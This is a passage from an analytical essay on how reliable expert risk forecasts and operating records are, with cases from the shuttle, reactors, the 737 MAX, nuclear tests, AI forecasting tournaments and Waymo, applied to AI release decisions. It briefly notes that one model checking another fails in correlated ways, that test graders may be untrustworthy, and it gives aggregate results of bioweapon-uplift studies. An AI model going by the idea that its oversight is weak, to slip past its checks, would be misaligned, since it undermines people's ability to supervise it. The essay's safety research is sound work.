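Staged release works only if incident data contain early warnings and either the company interprets them honestly or outsiders can check whether it has. The case for withholding the most dangerous systems is much stronger if experts are unreliable, records are too short and warnings go unnoticed. But if catastrophes usually have visible warning signs and companies act on them, withholding would give up a great deal for little extra safety.

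## How accurate experts have been about technology without precedent

As with the 787's battery, experts committed to predictions about spacecraft, nuclear reactors, another Boeing aircraft and nuclear weapons before anyone knew the outcomes.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, defends judging AI forecasts by the standard of these older industries. Their engineers had data, but the essay argues that the difference is one of degree. The engineers of the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

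### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Afterwards, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's internal estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

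NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That rate, about 1 in 68, is an average over 30 years in which NASA kept changing the vehicle, so it makes the engineers' estimate look more accurate than it was for the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's most recent risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report that gives slightly worse odds: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. If these figures are right, the engineers were too optimistic about the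 early flights by a factor of about ten.

The hindsight figures may be too high, because at those odds NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, which it did. The true risk of an early flight was probably somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Anywhere in that range, the managers' estimate was off by a factor of at least 1,000.

NASA could have roughly estimated the shuttle's early risk from the record of earlier rockets, although John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, said that "there was no way to know at the time". NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that boosted the shuttle off the pad, had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that great care might bring it down to 1 in 100.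 The shuttle had two of these boosters, so they alone implied a risk of between 1 in 25 and 1 in 50 per flight. A leaking booster seal destroyed Challenger on the programme's 25th flight.

NASA officials had rejected this record because it came from rockets without crews. They argued that crewed programmes were so much more careful that "engineering judgment" should replace the numbers. The dispute was over whether uncrewed rockets were the right reference class, and the crude count was far more accurate than the judgement that replaced it.

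The engineers also disagreed with each other about the shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA never lost a shuttle to its main engines in 135 flights, which suggests the consultant's estimate was too high, but that is too few flights to tell 1 in 300 from 1 in 10,000.

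NASA also had warnings from its own flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case through a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others. Officials treated a near miss as evidence of safety, much as Boeing later did when only one cell vented in a battery test.

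Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell after each accident, when the cause became obvious. It could also rise, as it did after a change to the fuel tank's foam, a piece of which destroyed Columbia. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive. More foam then broke off and hit the shuttle, and the overall risk went up by about 80%.

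### Reactor core melts

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first detailed attempt to calculate the risk of a whole nuclear power station. Its analysts traced the ways pumps, valves, pipes and operators could fail together, and added up the probabilities. They concluded that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year.

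How good this prediction was depends on which accidents one counts. The three well-known ones are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The first, third and fourth rows below come from Benjamin and colleagues, who put the world's total experience by 2014 at about 15,000 reactor-years.

| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
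| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors that melted (three did at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents worldwide up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Only accidents of a kind that analysts had modelled | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | About 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

There is a case for each row. Counting only American accidents fits the study, which was about American reactors, and no American regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design. But a single accident is hardly enough to calculate a rate. Stopping the count at Chernobyl shows how the record looked early on, but ending on an accident inflates the rate. Some people would also count partial melts at older plants, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

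The fourth row is the most favourable to the study. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. Three Mile Island escalated mainly because the control room's instruments didn't show the operators what was happening, a problem the study had left out. Chernobyl's operators did things that no risk analysis of the time covered. With those two accidents excluded, the observed rate is close to the prediction. This is decent evidence that engineers can calculate the risk of failures they have thought of. But anyone living near a reactor in 1975 wanted to know how often cores would melt for any reason, and the study underestimated that rate by a factor of roughly 4 to 10.

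Even that may be a little harsh. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%, which is unlikely but not absurd. The study also rightly drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when regulators were mostly worried about a large pipe breaking. Three Mile Island began with a small leak that the operators misread. In 1978, expert reviewers said they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. That was probably the fairest verdict available, and they reached it before any of the three accidents.

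### The 737 MAX

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, experts misjudged how pilots would react to a malfunction. Because MCAS, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down, relied on a single sensor, Boeing had to consider what would happen if it activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice within a few seconds and counter it with a procedure they already knew, so it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

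The simulator tests behind this rating were too easy. In them, Boeing made the aircraft's nose drop but left out the other effects of a broken sensor. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that the pilots in the accidents also had to deal with a shaking control column and several conflicting warnings.

The first crash, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. The same fault had caused a near miss on the same aircraft the day before. An extra pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor moving the tail surface and landed safely. Their written report left out much of what had happened, and the airline sent the aircraft up again.

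The FAA responded to the crash by ordering airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. Its engineers also did a standard risk calculation for aircraft already in service, estimating how often the sensor would fail and how often pilots would fail to recover. They concluded that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to about 4,800 aircraft over 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

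Doing so little after predicting 15 crashes was more defensible than it sounds, because the FAA was counting on a fix within months. The prediction covered 45 years, which works out to one crash every three years, and most of the 4,800 aircraft did not exist yet. Fewer than 400 were flying. If the fleet averaged 2,400 aircraft over the 45 years, a fleet of 400 would have a crash about once in 18 years, and the chance of one in the next five months would be only about 2%.

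Accepting that was wrong for two reasons. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, one crash in 18 years would be about one per 20 million flight hours, roughly 50 times the FAA's own limit for a catastrophic failure. The aircraft had also already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, when the fleet was even smaller, which suggested that the true rate might be much higher. A single crash is weak evidence of a rate, but the estimates in the calculation were weak evidence too.

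The FAA had a crash, a near miss and a worrying calculation by its own staff, but it still had to judge what they meant. Its decision depended on the same assumption as the original certification, that pilots who recognised the problem would cope. The Ethiopian pilots did recognise it and switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand.

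### Two calculations about nuclear bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and causing more fusion until the reaction spread around the world. Arthur Compton reportedly set his limit of 3 in a million for this danger.

When physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't, and in 1946 Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up a full analysis. Very hot air loses energy as radiation. They calculated that at any temperature this loss would exceed the energy released by fusion, even assuming a very high rate of fusion, so the reaction would die out. But they recommended more work because they thought the argument was complicated and its experimental basis poor. Countries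 have since exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere without igniting it.

The second calculation underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and that this reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

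Some of the best physicists in the world worked on each problem, and they knew that the stakes were high. One difference is that the Los Alamos designers of Castle Bravo wanted a best estimate of the yield, so leaving out one reaction made them wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues only needed to show that the worst case fell short of a threshold, so they could exaggerate every danger they knew of. Boeing's steel enclosure gave it the same advantage. But exaggerating known dangers does not protect against a reaction that nobody has thought of, such as the one the Castle Bravo designers missed.

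### What the famous cases leave out

A list like this one makes experts look worse than they are, because failures get investigated, as Challenger was by a presidential commission, and successes don't. Most new airliners have turned out about as safe as predicted, which is what first puzzled Downer. Experts have also been too pessimistic. In the 1960s, one analysis for NASA put the Apollo moon programme's chance of success at less than 5%, but NASA went on to land six crews on the moon and bring them all home.

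The historical record is also biased the other way, because it cannot include errors that killed everyone. If the physicists had been wrong that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record the error. A clean record on questions of that sort is therefore weaker evidence of expert accuracy than it looks.

A fairer approach is to measure, across whole programmes, successes included, how far the real risk exceeded the risk analysts knew about. Benjamin and colleagues did this for several launch systems and for reactors.

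| System | Early risk as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About 1 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| Commercial reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 |
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |

Delta did well because it wasn't really new. Its designers started from an older rocket called Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Soviet rockets did badly, and their designers had worked under extreme time pressure. For all the launch systems, the total risk halved about every 40 flights as engineers found and fixed problems they hadn't foreseen.

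Benjamin and colleagues suggest that engineers add a margin in advance for risks the calculation misses. The margin would be about four times the calculated risk for a new system built in a hurry, with new technology, by an organisation that gives its schedule or budget as much priority as safety. In the most extreme conditions it would be up to nine times. These multiples are only a rough guide, because most of the data come from rockets and the "known" risks for the shuttle were reconstructed decades later. An AI company would fit the description of a hurried developer of new technology quite well, but it has no calculated risk of catastrophe to multiply.

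The experts also made their worst errors when they predicted the smallest risks. When the known risk was a few per cent, as with rockets, they were wrong by a factor of ten at most. When they predicted a risk of 1 in 100,000, as the shuttle's managers did, or 1 in 10 million, as for the 787's battery, they were wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

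There is a mathematical reason for this pattern, and it is the subject of *Probing the Improbable*. A report that puts a catastrophe at 1 in a billion is assuming that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability without that assumption is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. Then the first term is just under 1 in a billion, and the second term is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would change almost nothing. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the chance of catastrophe given a flaw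 is only 1 in 1,000, and still get a total of 1 in a million.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong on about 1 to 2% of drug charts, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

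- The theory can be wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew about radioactivity.
- The theory can be right but the model built on it can leave something out, as at Castle Bravo.
- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

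One test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times larger than the 2 in a billion limit.

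The analysis contained a flaw. It relied partly on the observation that cosmic rays produce similar collisions in space without destroying planets, but people could only make that observation on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later suggested a probability below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> for a disaster at the larger collider at CERN. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

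A flaw in a risk estimate could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower. If the estimate is 50%, the error could be equally large in either direction, but if it is 1 in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. Taking such flaws seriously doesn't mean forbidding everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

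The risk if the argument is flawed, which was 1 in 100 in the example above, is harder to estimate. The result depends mostly on that number, and there is rarely any evidence for it. A bad argument that something is safe doesn't make the thing dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than before. So the formula is better for showing that a tiny estimate can't be trusted than for replacing it. The pencil example does suggest that the number should be higher where there is a plausible route to disaster, and Mythos Preview had already shown that it could break into major operating systems.

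Ord and colleagues also explain how to reduce the chance that a safety argument is flawed. The argument for the CERN collider has three layers, and all of them would have to be wrong for it to fail. The first is that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If that is wrong, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge, which seems unlikely. If that is wrong too, cosmic rays should have made black holes that destroyed certain dense stars long ago, but astronomers can still see those stars. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking theories against the operating record. If a theory predicts how often both small and large accidents will happen, people can test it by counting the small ones.

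### How well scientists judge their own uncertainty

Measuring calibration properly requires collecting many predictions made in the same way and scoring them all. Henrion and Fischhoff did this in 1986 for measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists publish each measurement with a margin of error, and more accurate measurements made later show whether the margin was wide enough.

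Physicists have often set their margins of error too small. In 1941 the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 km per second, give or take 4. The correct value is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated margin. Henrion and Fischhoff found the same overconfidence across several constants and many decades. Physicists can calculate the random scatter in their readings, but they have to judge how large an undetected fault in the equipment might be, and they tended to judge it too small.

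These people were careful, had no product to sell, and were measuring something that doesn't change. Engineers under commercial pressure are unlikely to do better when judging a machine that nobody has used.

### Scored forecasts about AI

Since 2022, several groups have collected exact predictions about AI and compared them with what happened. The largest early effort was a tournament of 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" who had done very well at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

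Later forecasters have made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

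Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress or came close to it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own well-known scenario of very rapid progress and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast, which they later revised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the 421 people the AI Digest surveyed for 2025, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, came close to predicting AI's results on several tests. Their predictions about developments outside the tests were less accurate.

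The most relevant forecasts for release decisions are about biology, because many AI companies treat help with biological weapons as a reason to restrict a model. Two studies collected such forecasts, and the experts were wrong in both, in opposite directions. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test about fixing problems in experiments. Most predicted this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

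The second study was about what people could do with that knowledge. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks involved in building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results.

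| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI matches top virologists on a written test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI who complete the laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
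| Novices with only the internet who complete them | 12% | 6.6% |

In the laboratory, AI made no measurable difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, with a median of 40% for the novices with AI. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, and very few novices in either group finished all the tasks, so the exact figures don't mean much. The models are also well out of date now. But the experts had underestimated how soon AI would know as much as a virologist, and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner do laboratory work.

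Safety cases make the same inference from test scores to real harm. These results suggest that experts can get that inference badly wrong even when the scores are accurate, and that their errors may understate the harm. A company that expects its model to stay below a dangerous level for a year is also forecasting capability, and such forecasts have usually been too low.

The outcome of a forecast is sometimes hard to establish. The 2025 forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, so Epoch AI counts the forecasters as wrong. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement about its own models, so the forecasters were predicting another group of experts' judgement rather than a measured harm.

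### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation means asking experts for probabilities by a fixed procedure instead of letting them talk until they agree. The organiser chooses questions with clear answers, has each expert give a range as well as a best guess, and combines the results by a rule set in advance.

Pooling forecasts helps a lot. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours those rules. Even so, where a trend exists, it is a good starting point for a forecast.

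The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests the experts. The organiser mixes the real questions with about ten others from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value that she thinks the answer has a 5% chance of being below, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks it has a 95% chance of being below. Over many questions, the true answer should fall outside the range from her low value to her high value about one time in ten. An expert whose ranges are narrow and miss about that often gets a large weight in the final answer, while one whose ranges miss too often may get none.

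The weights might just reward luck on the test questions. Colson and Cooke checked this in 2017 by calculating the weights from most of the test questions in 33 studies and trying them on the rest. The method worked, but not by a huge margin. The weighted answers scored better overall than a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. Their ranges were about half as wide as those of the average, but missed the truth somewhat more often.

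AI may soon make this sort of exercise much cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows yet how well they do on other types, including questions about what would happen if something else did. A company deciding whether to release an AI is asking a question of this last type, because it wants to know how much the release itself would change the risk.

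Elicitation can't help much if the test questions don't resemble the real one. Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on the others. The evidence so far is that this doesn't work for AI catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought it was that AI or anything else would wipe out humanity. A company could score its experts carefully and still not know whose estimate of the worst risk to believe.

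Agreement among experts does not mean that they have learned the answer. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasts moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the laboratory results and each other's answers. Some of that convergence was a reasonable response to new evidence about novices, but the convergence was not itself evidence about outbreaks, because a panel could converge just as closely without ever having thought of the way an outbreak would actually start.

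Very small probabilities also can't be checked in practice. A few hundred forecasts of "10%" are enough to find out whether the predicted events happen about one time in ten. Checking forecasts of "1 in 100,000" would take several hundred thousand of them, and only a handful would be expected to end in disaster.

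## How much operating experience it takes to show that a harm is rare

Using a system for long enough can confirm that a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, which collecting forecasts can't do. The rarer the failure is supposed to be, the longer this takes, and the time needed is easy to calculate by hand.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of 1 in 1,000 hours, and a failure in one hour doesn't make a failure in the next any more or less likely. As with the users in a staged release, its chance of having no failures is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of hours. For any small rate r, the chance of getting through T hours is very close to:

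P(no failures in T hours) = e<sup>−rT</sup>

where e is about 2.718. At 1 in 1,000, the machine has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure and a 5% chance of running for 3,000.

So if a machine has run for 3,000 hours without failing, either its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 or it has done something that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians say they are 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Since e<sup>−rT</sup> falls to 5% when rT reaches 3.0, the general rule for a failure-free record is the formula GS Yuasa used for its industrial cells, at 95% confidence instead of 60%:

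rate < 3 ÷ T, with 95% confidence

The 95% is not the probability that the machine is safe enough, because that also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

The table applies the rule to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 4 days |
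| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million (the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (the limit for a catastrophic failure) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume no failures. One failure raises the 3.0 in the rule to 4.7, so the fleet would have to fly 47 million hours instead of 30 million to support a claim of 1 in 10 million.

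### The 787's first 52,000 hours

At Boeing's predicted rate of one venting in 10 million flight hours, the 787 fleet should have had 0.0052 failures in its first 52,000 hours. The chance of two or more was:

1 − e<sup>−0.0052</sup> × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 1 in 74,000

The prediction for the 787's battery was almost certainly wrong, even if we are examining it only because the battery failed. An airliner has many systems, and the more it has, the more likely it is that one will do badly by chance. But even if the 787 had 1,000 systems with predictions like this one, and all the predictions were correct, the chance that any system would do so badly was only a little over 1%.

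It is harder to estimate how far the actual failure rate exceeded the prediction. Two failures in 52,000 hours is about 385 times the predicted rate, but with so few failures the 95% range runs from roughly 47 to 1,390 times. The count also stops just after the second failure, when airlines parked the aircraft. This inflates the estimated rate, as ending the reactor record at Chernobyl does. A standard correction is to leave out the last failure, which lowers the estimate to about 190 times the predicted rate. The 1 in 74,000 figure needs no such correction, because it is also the chance, at the predicted rate, that the second failure would come within 52,000 hours.

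All of this assumes a constant failure rate, which may be wrong. Both failures happened in January, as did the one at Narita a year later, and charging in the cold was one suspected cause. If the battery fails more often in winter, the rate over a whole year could be lower than estimated here.

A short record was therefore enough to refute Boeing's claim that venting was rare, but it could not have confirmed it. If neither battery had failed, 52,000 hours would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000 hours, a limit nearly 600 times Boeing's figure. Even a battery that failed as often as the real one, once in 26,000 hours, had a 14% chance of getting through those 52,000 hours without a failure.

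Boeing's estimate came from the much longer record of GS Yuasa's industrial cells, but the same limit applies. Suppose all 14,000 of those cells had run for one year without failing, for a total of about 123 million cell-hours. That would bound the failure rate at 2.4 in 100 million per cell-hour. A 787 carries 16 cells, so the bound for the aircraft is 16 times as high, or about 4 in 10 million flight hours. Even if industrial and aircraft use were exactly alike, this would be four times the rate Boeing predicted. The bound also ignores the time an aircraft spends parked, which is when the Boston battery failed. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year is on the ground for nearly twice as long, so including that time would almost triple the bound.

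### Attempts to get around the limit

Software engineers ran into this problem when computers began to fly airliners. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers a flight-control program that is meant to have a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure would be a poor basis for estimating a rate.

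Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate may not shorten the wait enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.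 In some other large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, two should fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers tended to get the same hard inputs wrong. An AI developer who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes has the same problem.

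To measure how often the versions fail together, engineers would need as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Suppose joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably not reveal any, and the engineers might then assume the versions fail independently and claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If a program makes one decision a month and engineers can test a decision in a tenth of a second, they could check it against the same target in 16 days. Frontier AI is a bit like this because a developer can run millions of test tasks at once, but a person or program also has to mark the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, that cheap computing has made very long simulated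 tests feasible. The main doubts now are whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program marking the results is trustworthy, and more test runs don't remove either one.

The 1993 paper also asks what someone should expect from a system about which they know nothing except that it has run for T hours without failing. Under one mathematical definition of knowing nothing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

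T ÷ (T + t)

A system that has run for T hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another T hours without failure. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure needs to have seen a billion already, or to have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

Past success with a development method gives less confidence than one might hope. If a company has used a method n times and it has always worked, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), by a similar calculation. After ten successes in ten attempts, that is 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini think nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software.

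They don't rule out software in critical systems. A draft guideline from Britain's nuclear inspectors, for example, barred designers from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection, so that the plant's safety didn't depend on a claim nobody could check.

### What driverless cars have shown

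Driverless cars are the best test of how much an operating record can show, because there are counts of both crashes and miles. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is the 3 ÷ T rule again, with miles instead of hours. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

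A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, instead of showing that it is below a limit, a developer would need to see about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car causes them no more often than human drivers do.

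When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles in six years, nearly always with a trained person ready to take over. Google's project became the company Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation.

For injuries, the results are clear. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities:

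| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The 95% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Chance could not plausibly explain the whole difference between the 58 crashes expected and the 3 that occurred.

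The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has partly checked the company's figures. It took the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed those too minor for a person to have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of injury crashes at 81% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million miles. This is very close to the company's own figure, though both analyses rely on mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. Its competitors had to report their crashes but not their miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any of them.

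Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough to show how their rate of deaths compares with that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, this would barely show that they were no worse than people, and showing that they were five times better would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a meaningful comparison, and it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It points instead to a study in which it reconstructed real fatal crashes in an Arizona suburb and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study relies on engineering judgement because the driving record is too short. It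 is useful evidence, but it covers only the kinds of crash that people cause.

Ten years later, Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion has held up. They said that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test driving them before release, and Waymo did not do so. It drove most of its miles while carrying passengers. Waymo bases each decision to release new software on a safety case, and afterwards uses the crash record to check whether its process is working. That record now strongly supports the earlier decisions, but it did not exist when Waymo made them.

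### Combining engineering with a clean record

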